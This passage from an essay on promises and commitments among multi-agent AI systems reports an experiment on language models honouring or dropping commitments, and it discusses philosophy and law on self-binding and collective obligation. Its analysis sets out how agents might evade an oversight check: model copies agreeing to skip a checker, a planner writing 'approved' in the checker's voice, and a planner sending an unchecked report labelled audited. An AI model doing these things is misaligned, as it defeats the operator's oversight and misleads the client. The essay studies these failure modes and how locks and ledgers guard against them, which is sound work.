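Wei and colleagues tested whether language models follow the ordinary rule. In each episode, a team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering 12 monitor arms once the supplier's quote arrives. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves to keep it the same regardless of who cancelled later. Then someone tries to cancel: the requester, a peer the requester has named to decide, an ordinary peer, the requester's manager, or a bot. They may cancel outright, hint that the action is no longer needed, report that the requester has cancelled, or say that the action has become impossible. In one version, the requester cancels and a peer then tells the assistant to go ahead. In another, nobody cancels.

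The researchers combined 15 such situations with two operator policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, which gave 1,440 episodes. They used the episodes for two kinds of promise to tune the test and took their results from the remaining 1,080.

An assistant can wrongly drop a promise because someone without standing to cancel it said to, or wrongly carry one out after someone with standing released it. A model that never drops a promise avoids the first error but makes the second every time it is released, so neither error rate means much alone. The table gives both rates, in percent, for episodes in which the operator had no policy on who may cancel.

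| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Dropped on the word of someone without standing | Performed after a valid release | Obeyed a peer's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8 | 18 | 67 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 19 | 53 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 61 | 32 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31 | 64 | 4 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 58 | 21 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 28 | 0 | 8 |

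The first column, where nobody had cancelled the promise, is a baseline for the second, where someone without standing had. Llama dropped promises about as often in both, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the invalid cancellation. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline failures came from promises to post an announcement whose text the requester had not supplied. The model sensibly asked for the text, received a scripted reply that the post was still wanted, and never posted. Wei and colleagues treat this as a fault in the test.

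Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the condition came true a few turns later. Qwen3.5 9B went ahead in 69% of episodes even when the requester had cancelled directly. Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone, mostly without asking the requester. Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise in 89% of episodes after a peer cancelled directly and in 97% after the manager did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rates were 83% and 100%.

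GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when a message left room for doubt, but less so when the message came from a manager. It checked with the requester in 89% of episodes when a peer reported that the requester had cancelled, but never when the manager reported the same thing. A manager may well be more likely to know, but a second-hand report from anyone is only evidence of a release.

Nearly all the models made the mistake shown in the last column of the table. A peer who cannot cancel Alice's request also cannot revive it after she has cancelled it. If K's client cancels the report and the analyst proposes finishing it anyway, K may do so, but it no longer owes the client anything.

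In half of the episodes, the operator's policy stated that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel, that a manager has no such authority by default, and that the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. This paragraph largely eliminated the larger models' deference, and the share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly rose from 50% to 81%. It helped much less with models that lost track of cancellations. Qwen3.5 9B still performed 62% of released promises, and GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 21% to 49%.

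### Recording whether a promise still stands

A rule about who may cancel a promise is little help to an agent that has forgotten the cancellation. Wei and colleagues therefore gave the models a list of open promises and the people they were owed to. The list made the models less likely to obey the wrong person, but it made some of them more likely to perform a released promise. Gemma's rate of performing released promises rose from 53% to 74%, because the list still showed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line recording the release, the rate fell to 32%.

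In those trials the researchers supplied the correct information, which an agent in actual use would not have. They then let five of the models keep their own ledgers, with one tool to add a promise and another to change its status to open, released, done or on hold. The model had to record who caused each change, and the software showed it the ledger after every message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had never performed a promise after being released from it.

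| Model | Performed after a valid release: no ledger → ledger | Recorded a release by someone without standing: ledger → ledger and policy | Handled correctly: policy only → ledger only → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67 → 6 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 33 → 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 → 4 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 35 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 24 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 27 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 → 0 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 39 → 73 |
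| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 43 → 83 |

With the ledger, the models almost stopped carrying out promises they had been released from, except Llama, which recorded the releases but mostly carried out the promises anyway. Without the policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on those entries. After subtracting ordinary forgetting, Gemma wrongly dropped 55% of promises with the ledger, compared with 11% without it. The ledger and the policy worked best together, though the improvement over the policy alone was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna.

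The workplace was artificial, every episode was one continuous conversation of at most 29 steps, and no assistant restarted. A restart would probably make a false entry more harmful. If the planner marks the client's report "released" on Monday because the analyst said so, it can still see the analyst's message and might notice the mistake. After a restart on Tuesday, it may have only the word "released". K's ledger should therefore record who cancelled, in what words, and where the original message is, so that later members can judge whether the sender had standing.

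### Hobbes's argument

The client, not K, holds the power of release over the report. The rule that nothing goes out unchecked is different, because the agents made it for themselves. In the simplest version, a single member, such as the planner, would write in its notes, without consulting anyone, that it will send nothing unchecked. If this is a promise, the planner is both promisor and promisee and can release itself whenever it likes.

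Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody can be bound in this way. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws he makes. Since the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, he was free of it all along: "he is free, that can be free when he will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the modern version of the argument, which Marcus Singer published in 1959:

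1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If A and B are the same person, the first two premises give that person a power that the third denies. Singer concludes that there are no duties to oneself and that a "promise to oneself" is only a figure of speech for being determined.

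Many philosophers reply that nobody can waive some duties to oneself, such as self-respect. That reply does not cover the planner's rule, since whoever made the rule can surely repeal it. Others reject the third premise. G. A. Cohen answers Hobbes that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, makes the same point about promising, since an ordinary promisee can release the promisor at any moment and nobody infers that the promisor was never bound. Tim Oakley also defends self-release, but Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, objects that Oakley's conclusion covers only duties that concern oneself, which need not be owed to oneself.

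Muñoz shows where Hobbes's reasoning fails by putting it into the logic of permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, Hobbes needs the principle

◊◊p → ◊p,

that whatever one may make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz imagines a law against birthday cakes under which anyone may petition for an exemption. A citizen who has not petitioned is allowed to petition, and would then be allowed to bake a cake, but is not allowed to bake one now. Similarly, the planner may be free to delete its rule and then send a draft unchecked, without being free to send the draft while the rule stands.

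This makes the rule consistent, but the rule may still be pointless. A planner that can delete it at will seems to have no reason to get drafts checked, only a reason to delete the rule before sending an unchecked draft. Muñoz accepts this result and thinks some duties to other people are similar. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know the friend will gladly release you if you ask. You owe your friend the lift, but in Muñoz's view the promise gives you no reason to drive to the airport, since you could phone and ask to be released instead. He relies on a principle he calls Stability, that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on your not doing it.

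In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab thinks Muñoz has misapplied his own principle. The duty to the obliging friend depends on whether you ask to be released, not on whether you drive. If you stay at home without phoning, you break your promise. Schaab also doubts that a duty could give no reason to comply, because it would make no sense to blame anyone for ignoring such a duty.

Schaab thinks that releasing oneself from a commitment is harder than Hobbes assumed. Schaab discusses Yuliya Kanygina's account, which requires the person to act on considered commitments. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty to look after his health, but a leading scientist who does so after weighing the risks may have. On Schaab's own account, people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. If someone owes it to himself as a philosopher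 to finish a paper, he can't cancel that duty merely because, as a gamer, he would rather play. Paul Schofield had compared a person who can waive a duty to herself with a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that the detainee is still somewhat restrained and that the keys may be hard to use.

This account suits the three agents quite well. If they all run on one model and count as a single agent, their agreement was a promise that agent made to itself. The promise might still be binding, because only an act in the checker's role would count as the checker's consent, and the planner's wish to send the draft quickly does not belong to that role. But people find it hard to release themselves because they cannot easily change what they care about, whereas a language model can adopt the checker's voice for a sentence, write "approved", and return to being the planner.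 The operator would have to separate the roles more strictly, for example by accepting approval only from an agent that has the checker's instructions and no others.

### Letting someone else hold the power

People who don't trust themselves can give the power of release to someone else. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent.

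The document alone defeats Hobbes's argument, since the nobleman can no longer free himself when he likes. But his wife made her promise to him, so it seems that he can release her from it and then get her consent. He cannot prevent this by wording the promise more strictly. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general later tells them to retreat, they should retreat. An attempted release may be refused if something has clouded the promisee's judgment, as when a friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes keeps refusing while you beg for one. But the nobleman is not confused and has merely changed his mind.

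Parfit thinks the wife can still reasonably consider herself bound, but only if she regards the young man she married as someone her husband has replaced. On that view, the young man she made the promise to no longer exists and so can't release her, which makes her commitment like a promise to someone who has died.

Suppose that on Monday the three agents asked an employee of the operator to block any unchecked document, even if they later begged her to let it through. On Thursday the new models ask her to let one through. If she made her promise to K, then K can release her through its present members, much as the general can withdraw his order. If she made it to Monday's three agents personally, nobody can release her, and replacing the models has made the procedure permanent, which hardly anyone would want. Agents that ask for such a promise should therefore state who can cancel it once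 they are gone.

The nobleman may also be treating his later self badly. Schofield argues that people owe it to themselves not to severely restrict their own future choices, using Parfit's nobleman as an example. He thinks they cannot waive this duty in advance, because the later point of view is not yet available. Muñoz objects that this would forbid having one's wisdom teeth out, which imposes pain on a later self for that same self's benefit. The objection is weaker when one agent imposes a burden and another bears it. Monday's members would not suffer if their rule made Thursday's work impossible, so they have more reason than the nobleman to leave their successors a way out.

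### What the members can cancel together

Joint commitment gives groups another answer to Hobbes. In Gilbert's theory, no member can cancel a joint commitment alone, so each depends on the others for release, as the nobleman depends on his wife. A planner may be able to cancel a rule in its private notes by deciding to break it, but the same decision does not cancel a rule in the agreement among the three.

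According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert holds in *Rights and Demands* (2018) that a joint decision gives each party a right against every party, including itself, that they carry the decision through. If a planner and a checker jointly decide on a check, a planner that skips it would therefore violate both the checker's right and its own. This is surprising, but it avoids the usual paradox of binding oneself if the planner cannot give up its own right without the checker.

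Hobbes's argument still applies to the three agents taken together. He expressly included sovereign assemblies, and an assembly can repeal its laws. If the planner, the analyst and the checker all want to send a draft unchecked, they can first agree to drop the rule without wronging anyone. Cohen's reply applies here too, so the rule binds them until they drop it. The protection it gives depends on how hard it is to get all three to agree to drop it.

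Three copies of one model with similar instructions may not differ in temper, knowledge and interests as three people in an office usually do, so there may be no one to object when a member proposes dropping a commitment. For example, the planner posts that the draft is urgent and proposes skipping the check this once, and the other two agree because the reasoning that persuaded the planner also persuades them. They have met Gilbert's condition for cancelling, but the need for everyone's consent has not stopped them from dropping the check. Their consent, like that of Muñoz's obliging friend, could be counted on before anyone asked. Two of the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment dropped a promise on a peer's word more than four times in five. The peer in that test had no standing, but the result suggests that such models would not often hold out against a colleague who proposed dropping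 a rule.

Extending Kanygina's condition to groups, so that a release counts only if each member has properly considered it, could disqualify such easy agreement. But if an unreflective "agreed" was enough to create the rule, it is hard to see why it should not be enough to cancel it. A more practical remedy is to make the members differ. The operator could run the checker on another company's model, or judge it only by the errors it catches, so that it gains nothing from an early delivery.

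Restarts and replacements raise the question of whose agreement is needed to cancel a joint commitment. If the restarted members are the same parties as on Monday, they can cancel the rule together, even though none of them remembers why they made it. Thursday's models can also cancel it if they have joined the agreement, and otherwise it does not bind them. So Monday's members cannot use a joint commitment to hold Thursday's members to a rule they all reject. The promise to the client is different, because a change in K's membership does not give K the client's power of release.

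Could Monday's members have barred all later members from ever cancelling the rule? Legislatures face the same problem, and Hart distinguished two ways in which a legislature might be all-powerful. It might have complete power at every moment, so that it can repeal anything an earlier parliament enacted but cannot bind a later one. Or it might be able to limit its own power permanently, leaving later parliaments with less. Rousseau thought it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* examines how government by consent can allow a founding convention to pre-empt the consent of later citizens.

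Most constitutions allow amendments but make them slow or difficult. K's members could likewise require a day's notice, a written reason and a unanimous vote to cancel the checking rule. But if a quick unanimous vote is enough to change that procedure, they can drop these requirements first and cancel the rule a minute later. To prevent this, they would need something that they cannot undo by agreement among themselves.

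### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This is precommitment, in which an agent changes its future options instead of taking on an obligation, such as a promise, about how to use them.

The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment. His chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists passion, changes of preference, and time-inconsistency as things people use precommitment against. Time-inconsistency means that a plan that seemed best in advance stops seeming best when the moment comes. People may remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from learning about it. Seneca says that Julius Caesar burned letters his opponents had sent to Pompey, because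 he preferred not to know whom he had reason to be angry with.

All four methods could enforce the checking rule. The operator could set up the mail tool to reject any document without the checker's approval, which removes the option of skipping the check. It could deduct from the planner's computing budget for every unchecked document, though this works only if the planner responds to such penalties. It could delay any unchecked document by an hour, so that other members have time to object. Or it could withhold the client's address from the planner until the checker has approved the draft.

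A precommitment works whether or not the agent can owe anything to anyone, so an operator can install a lock without first settling whether language models have wills. It also works on agents that don't know about it. The lock on the mail tool would stop Thursday's planner even if the planner had never read the rule. This matters because Monday's agents are more likely to lose information or be replaced than to change what they want, which was the danger Ulysses guarded against. But a lock alone gives nobody grounds for complaint. If the planner finds another way to send the draft, it wrongs the checker only if the two also had an agreement.

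In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one begging at the mast. The answer is easy in the story because Ulysses knew beforehand what the song would do to him, but it is much less clear with agents. If Thursday's planner wants the lock opened because a stranger emailed it to hurry, the operator should trust Monday's planner. But if it wants the lock opened because the checker has crashed and the client's board meets in an hour, Thursday's planner knows more than Monday's did. An earlier decision should prevail when the agents foresaw the situation and had grounds to expect worse judgment in it, not merely because it came first.

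### Can a group tie itself to a mast?

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), from the same book as *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster doubts a comparison many writers have made between a nation's constitution and the ropes that bound Ulysses. He traces it back to Spinoza, who mentions that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. Elster once found the comparison attractive, but came to doubt it for two reasons. First, people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. Second, Ulysses had a crew to hold him to his decision, but a society has nobody outside it to do the same, so it can usually undo its own constraints if enough of its members want to.

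The first doubt applies fully to K, because a lock that Monday's agents request will mostly constrain their successors. If the new models are different parties, the lock is "self-binding" only for the collective as a whole.

The second doubt applies less to K than to a nation, because K has an operator outside it. The operator can keep the lock where no member can reach it, so that even a unanimous vote will not open it. But the operator can still open the lock whenever it likes, so from the client's point of view the constraint is much like a law that Hobbes's sovereign can repeal.

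### A lock, a promisee and a keeper

K could strengthen its rule by putting a lock on the mail tool, making a promise to someone outside the group, or giving a third party the only authoritative copy of the agreement. These methods have different effects when all three members want to skip the check.

| Device | If every member wants to skip the check | Who can lift it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
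| Software lock | The document stays where it is | Whoever controls the software | Applies the rule even in cases nobody foresaw |
| Promise to the client | They can send the document, but they break the promise | The client | The client may never find out |
| Third-party keeper of the record | They can drop the rule, but only openly | The members, by telling the keeper | Does not prevent a breach |

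The promise to the client is the most direct answer to Hobbes, because it gives the power of release to someone who is neither a member nor the operator. If K promises the client to check every document before sending it, it no longer matters how readily the three copies agree with one another. But the client may also release K too readily, for instance whenever it is told that a document is urgent. It could guard against this as the nobleman did. Muñoz mentions two cases from Daniel Kading in which a promisee no longer has the power of release, either because the promisee has promised not to use it or because the promisee has transferred it to someone else. The client could transfer the power to its own auditor. All of this requires that K, or the operator behind it, can make a promise.

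If an independent keeper holds the agreement and accepts changes only when all three members have signed them, the planner cannot quietly edit the log or invent a release. Restarted members also have one version to consult. But the keeper is only a witness, so it is not wronged when the planner skips the check. Nor can it excuse the planner, unless the members have made its consent necessary for any change, as the nobleman did with his wife's.

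Commitment devices can also help convince others. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window shows the other that they can no longer swerve. If an agent were a short program, a client could read it and see what it would do on Friday. Nobody can yet read a large language model that way with confidence. The client could instead test the model in invented situations, or pay an expert to do so, but would learn little about the planner that takes over on Thursday.

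A good reputation is evidence more about the operator than about any one member, because the operator stays in business from week to week and can lose customers. This evidence is weakest when the stakes are unusually high, since an operator might sacrifice its reputation for a large enough gain. A simple lock is easier to inspect than a model and keeps working when the model changes. The client would still need to know that K has no second mail tool and that the operator cannot remove the lock without notice.

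Simple devices handle exceptions badly. A lock that stops every unchecked document would also stop a one-line message warning the client that the report will be late. If the checker breaks down on Friday, the lock could make K miss the deadline, and a lock that K had installed itself would be a poor excuse. One solution is to let the client open the lock. The client may prefer an unchecked report on Friday to a checked one on Monday, and if K promised the client both the check and the deadline, the client is entitled to choose between them. The software would have to confirm that the request came from the client, or from someone the client had named, before letting the document through.

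## Who is bound

On Friday the client writes to ask where the report is. The client might have a claim against the collective K, the three agents that made the promise on Monday, the three that replaced them, the operator, or the companies that developed the models. Perhaps nobody owes the client a report. Several of these parties may also owe the client something, because a group and its members can have different obligations concerning the same work.

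### What the group owes and what its members owe

Suppose the new analyst replies that its own section is finished and that the planner is to blame for the delay. Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, explains why this reply fails. He imagines a construction crew whose shed collapses in the first rain. The customer demands a refund, and one worker refuses to return his share of the money because his part of the work was sound. But the customer never had a separate agreement with him. He owed his part of the work to the crew, which owed the customer a whole shed.

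Heim distinguishes the content of a commitment (what someone must do to fulfil it) from its holder (the party who can claim it). When friends share a pizza, the group owes the restaurant the full price and each friend owes the others a fair share. The shares add up to the price, so the content is the same at both levels, but the holders differ. A friend who pays too little is accountable to the other friends, and the waiter can reasonably ask them to settle it among themselves.

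For K, the two levels might look like this:

C(K, client, true, deliver the audited report by Friday)

C(analyst, {planner, checker}, the accounts have arrived, draft the report).

The first commitment is owed to the client and the second to the analyst's colleagues. If the analyst emailed its section to the client and said it had done its share, it would be like a friend who gives the waiter five dollars and refuses to discuss the rest of the bill.

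The two levels can also fail separately. In another of Heim's examples, four friends watching television agree to go to the shop when the programme ends. If three get up, the one who stays on the couch has failed the others. If nobody gets up, the group has not done what it decided, but none can fairly blame another, because nobody agreed to get up first.

Some philosophers would say that a group's commitment is only shorthand for its members' commitments. Heim points out that a group often commits to something before anyone has decided who will do what. K did this if the planner wrote to the client before dividing up the work. A defender of the shorthand view can reply that each member was already committed to doing its part, whatever that turned out to be. Heim thinks this reply merely describes being party to a commitment larger than one's own.

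### Groups that can act but cannot decide

Everyone would hold the groups in Heim's examples responsible for paying their bills. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that other groups can do things together but cannot have an obligation to do them. If Hannah plays the piano and Jane plays the flute, they can play a duet, even if they have never met. On Collins's account, a group can bring about an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of actions that would reliably produce it. Fifty philosophers at a conference cannot hit fifty bull's-eyes tonight, because even if each of them aimed well, they would succeed only by a fluke.

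By this standard, almost any three competent agents can produce an audited report. Collins thinks an obligation requires something more, because obligations guide action by guiding decisions. People make demands of adults, companies and states, which can decide how to respond, but not of volcanoes or pills. A group that is not an agent makes no decisions of its own. If the planner, the analyst and the checker each decide to finish the report, they have made three separate decisions, even if each decision depends on the others. Similarly, one driver may decide to turn left if the car in front does, while the driver in front has decided to turn left if the car behind signals, but people wouldn't say the two had made a decision together.

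Collins uses Carol Rovane's test of group agency, under which a group is an agent once there is a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences and other attitudes fit together. K's rule for settling disagreements is something like such a commitment, which three agents that only pass drafts around lack. Collins's argument doesn't show that these three owe nothing, because she limits it to very large groups such as humanity or carbon emitters. She imagines God or aliens ordering humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. No single listener could act on that as an instruction. But if three agents read "finish the report" in a shared channel, each would know roughly how to begin. They might therefore jointly hold one obligation without forming a group agent, and Collins allows that this may be plausible for two people.

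### The collective

If K is organised like a company, there is a good case for treating K itself as the one that owes the report. The promise was made in its name, it existed on both Monday and Friday, and its present members can write the report. Pettit holds that a group agent depends on the acquiescence of its members, "founders or latecomers", so on his view it doesn't matter that none of the present members was there at the start. Members needn't care about the group's goals either. Someone who works only for the wages is still a member if they know that following instructions contributes to what the group does.

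K may even have aims that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. In a common design, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither pursues the reward, but the pair behaves as a single agent that does. Similarly, the planner may aim for speed and the checker for no errors, while K reliably pursues correct reports delivered on time.

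A more serious doubt is whether K is distinct from its operator. Pettit considers a group in which a single spokesperson settles everything the group seeks and believes. One could call this a group agent, but he notes that one could also call it a single agent, a dictator whose wishes other people carry out. If the operator's staff decide each of K's goals and deadlines, the operator is probably just acting through K. K looks more like a separate party if its members reach positions through their own votes and revisions, including positions that nobody at the operator chose.

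K may also have too little at stake. Pettit thinks a group can rule out changing its mind because it foresees the benefits of proving that it keeps its word. A company that keeps its promises gains customers, but the customers K wins belong to the operator. An operator could give K some stake by assigning it more work or more freedom when it delivers on time. This would only help if K's members responded to such rewards as a group.

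On Friday, then, the client can reasonably hold K to the report if K has a decision procedure, an authorized way to make promises, and some independence from the operator, and if language models can acquiesce in a role as Pettit requires. Otherwise, "K owes the report" may still be a useful ledger entry, but the client needs to look for someone else to hold to the promise.

### The agents that made the promise

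Although a promise ordinarily binds whoever makes it, Monday's planner was not personally bound if it wrote the promise as K's spokesperson, just as an employee who signs a contract for a firm is not personally bound by it. The planner would have an obligation of its own only if it had also promised for itself, for example by writing "I will personally see that this reaches you".

Even then the client could get little from it on Friday, because the planner restarted on Tuesday and its model left the role on Thursday. If the operator had saved Monday's context and could run the old planner again for an hour, the planner might help explain what "audited" was supposed to mean, as a retired employee might. But the client could not demand the report from it unless it had made a personal promise.

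The old planner may still have done something wrong. If it promised Friday without asking whether the others had time, it misled the client on Monday, whatever happened later. The client can complain about this to K or the operator, which can investigate and answer for it. There may be nobody left to blame personally, as when a firm discovers a mistake made by a clerk who has since died.

### The agents now in place

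The current members do not personally owe the client the report just because they are the only agents that can finish it. The new checker has promised the client nothing, and K's promise does not become three personal promises when the operator replaces members. The client may write to the new planner because the planner receives messages for K, and the planner should answer on K's behalf. "I wasn't here on Monday" may be true, but it does not release K from its promise, just as the worker who built only part of the shed could not use that fact to excuse the group.

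A current member of K that has joined the group's commitments owes the other members a part of the work. If the roles or the task list assign the draft to the analyst and the analyst does nothing, it has failed the other two. If the entry reads only "audited report, Friday", all three may get on with other jobs. K would then have failed the client, though no member would clearly have failed another. Writing a name beside each task prevents this.

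A new member cannot do its part without knowing what that part is, so it also owes it to its colleagues to check the record before starting other work. An agent that can search the log should look for open promises, but one that sees only what the software puts in its context can only ask about them. Kozobarich found that agents in the AI Village rarely consulted the guides their colleagues had written, so an operator would be unwise to rely on members to check the record unprompted.

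A member that cannot finish its part, perhaps because it is about to restart, should pass the task on. The handoff is complete only when another member, or its own restarted successor, can be expected to see the task and take it up, so leaving a note in a folder that nobody opens is not enough. If no member can do the work, someone has to tell the client and the operator while there is still time to make other arrangements.

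Telling the client could conflict with loyalty to the group. Suppose the planner intends to send an unchecked report on Friday and call it audited, and the checker warns the client privately. Heim thinks a whistle-blower steps outside the group and can expect a sharp rebuke for not raising the matter internally, though she may still be doing the right thing, all things considered. The checker's case is easier than most because K owes the client an audited report. If the checker has already objected inside the group without success, its warning serves K's commitment better than sending the unchecked report would.

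On Gilbert's theory, a member that has not entered into any joint commitment owes its colleagues none of this. K's obligation to the client would remain, but getting the work done would depend on the operator's instructions.

### Promising another agent's work

The word "audited" in Monday's promise depended on the checker. Suppose the planner had also written, "Our checker will go through every figure by Thursday." One agent cannot put another under an obligation merely by announcing it. If one of Heim's friends told the waiter that another would wash the dishes, the other would owe the restaurant no washing-up. The planner's sentence can therefore mean several things:

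| Reading | Who owes the client what | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The planner promises for itself | The planner owes an effort to get the figures checked | Some way of asking the checker |
| The planner promises for the checker | The checker owes a check | The checker's authorisation |
| The planner promises for K | K owes a checked report | Authority to speak for K |

The last reading fits the message best, and it doesn't put the checker under an obligation to the client. The checker may owe K the work, but only if it has accepted a role in which the planner sets its deadlines. If it hasn't, K has promised something it cannot demand from its own checker. K must then persuade the checker, find another one, or tell the client that it cannot keep its promise.

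Authority to bind a party has to come from that party or someone entitled to act for it. The law relaxes this a little by recognizing apparent authority as well as actual authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an essay on customer-service chatbots, distinguishes the two. A chatbot's actual authority comes from the scripts and protocols that the company gave it. Its apparent authority depends on what the company does to lead a reasonable customer to rely on it, such as giving it the company's branding and an official role. The operator could therefore be answerable for a deadline that it had privately told the planner not to offer. The planner's own confidence would not be enough, because the misleading conduct has to be the operator's.

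The planner can promise that the report will be checked, but even with full authority it shouldn't promise that the report will pass. If the planner's promise to the client obliged the checker to approve the report, the approval would be worthless. If the checker finds errors on Friday morning, K may miss its deadline, but the checker will have met its own obligation.

### The operator before the courts

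The operator chose to put the planner in touch with clients, took the fee, and operated throughout the week. It also has staff who could finish the report, and it could refund the fee. If it gave the planner the job of agreeing deadlines, the client has a more secure claim against the operator than against any other party. The objection that nobody at the operator knew about this promise is weak, because a firm doesn't know every date its sales staff agree to either.

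Courts have had to decide similar cases without a theory of machine promises. The best known is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the refund.

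Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

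The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, although people often cite the case as though the airline had to keep its chatbot's promise. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. K's client could make the same claim if Monday's message was already misleading when the planner sent it, for example because the operator had not set anything up to run the agents before Friday. Tang and colleagues would call that promise empty. If the promise was sound on Monday but K failed to keep it, the client would need to rely on a contract instead. Barry Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

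Later courts have not all found the company liable, but Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected the defence that users could check for themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". That case, too, concerned information and not a promise.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China did consider a promise made by an AI system. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked the system about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang challenged it, the system offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. City News Service reports that it also advised him to sue in that court. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court ruled that an AI lacks the legal status to make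 binding expressions of intent by itself, and that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The two kinds of decision are fairly easy to reconcile. Air Canada's chatbot was doing its job when it explained the airline's fares to a customer. Nobody had given Liang's system the job of offering compensation, and anyone should be suspicious of a search assistant that promises 100,000 yuan. K's client is in a position closer to Moffatt's, because it was buying a report from a business whose agent discussed a delivery date. If a planner offered the client a free audit every year for life, the situation would be closer to Liang's.

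Gowling WLG draws a stricter lesson, that an AI cannot act as a company's agent or representative at all. Even so, a company might be bound if the law treats the system as its instrument. The Model Law on Automated Contracting takes this approach. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, and who benefited.

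On these criteria, Monday's message would almost certainly count as the operator's. Restarts and replacements would not change this, because the operator was using the system on all five days. The operator also could not disown the message merely because it was unexpected. However, an optional article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under that article, the other party could not hold the operator to the free audits for life.

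The drafters also discussed how to find a state of mind behind a contract that no human reviewed. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment. They left the question to judges, but the suggestion also helps with Searle's condition that a promisor must intend to take on an obligation. An operator that configures a planner to agree deadlines with paying clients has shown that intention in advance, even if the planner has none.

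A model law has no effect until a state enacts it, but businesses can already set terms in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project by the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL to draft such terms. For instance, the operator and the client could agree that a delivery date counts as the operator's commitment only if it appears on a numbered order.

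### What the law leaves open

UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The commission was writing rules for trade and needed to connect each message to a person whom a court could deal with. It was not making a finding about minds and groups, so its description does not settle whether K is bound. The commission also separates attribution from liability, so identifying whose message it was is only a preliminary step towards deciding what that person owes.

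Legal and moral debts do not always arise together or fall on the same person. Courts will rarely enforce a friend's casual promise to help Stephanie move house, but the friend still owes her the help. A parent may have to pay for a window that a child broke, while the child may still owe the neighbour an apology. Löhr compares a company's relation to its chatbot with a parent's relation to a child. He also observes that when lawmakers fill a responsibility gap with a new rule, they acknowledge that the gap existed. A statute that makes the operator pay is therefore compatible both with K having owed the report all along and with nobody having owed it before the statute.

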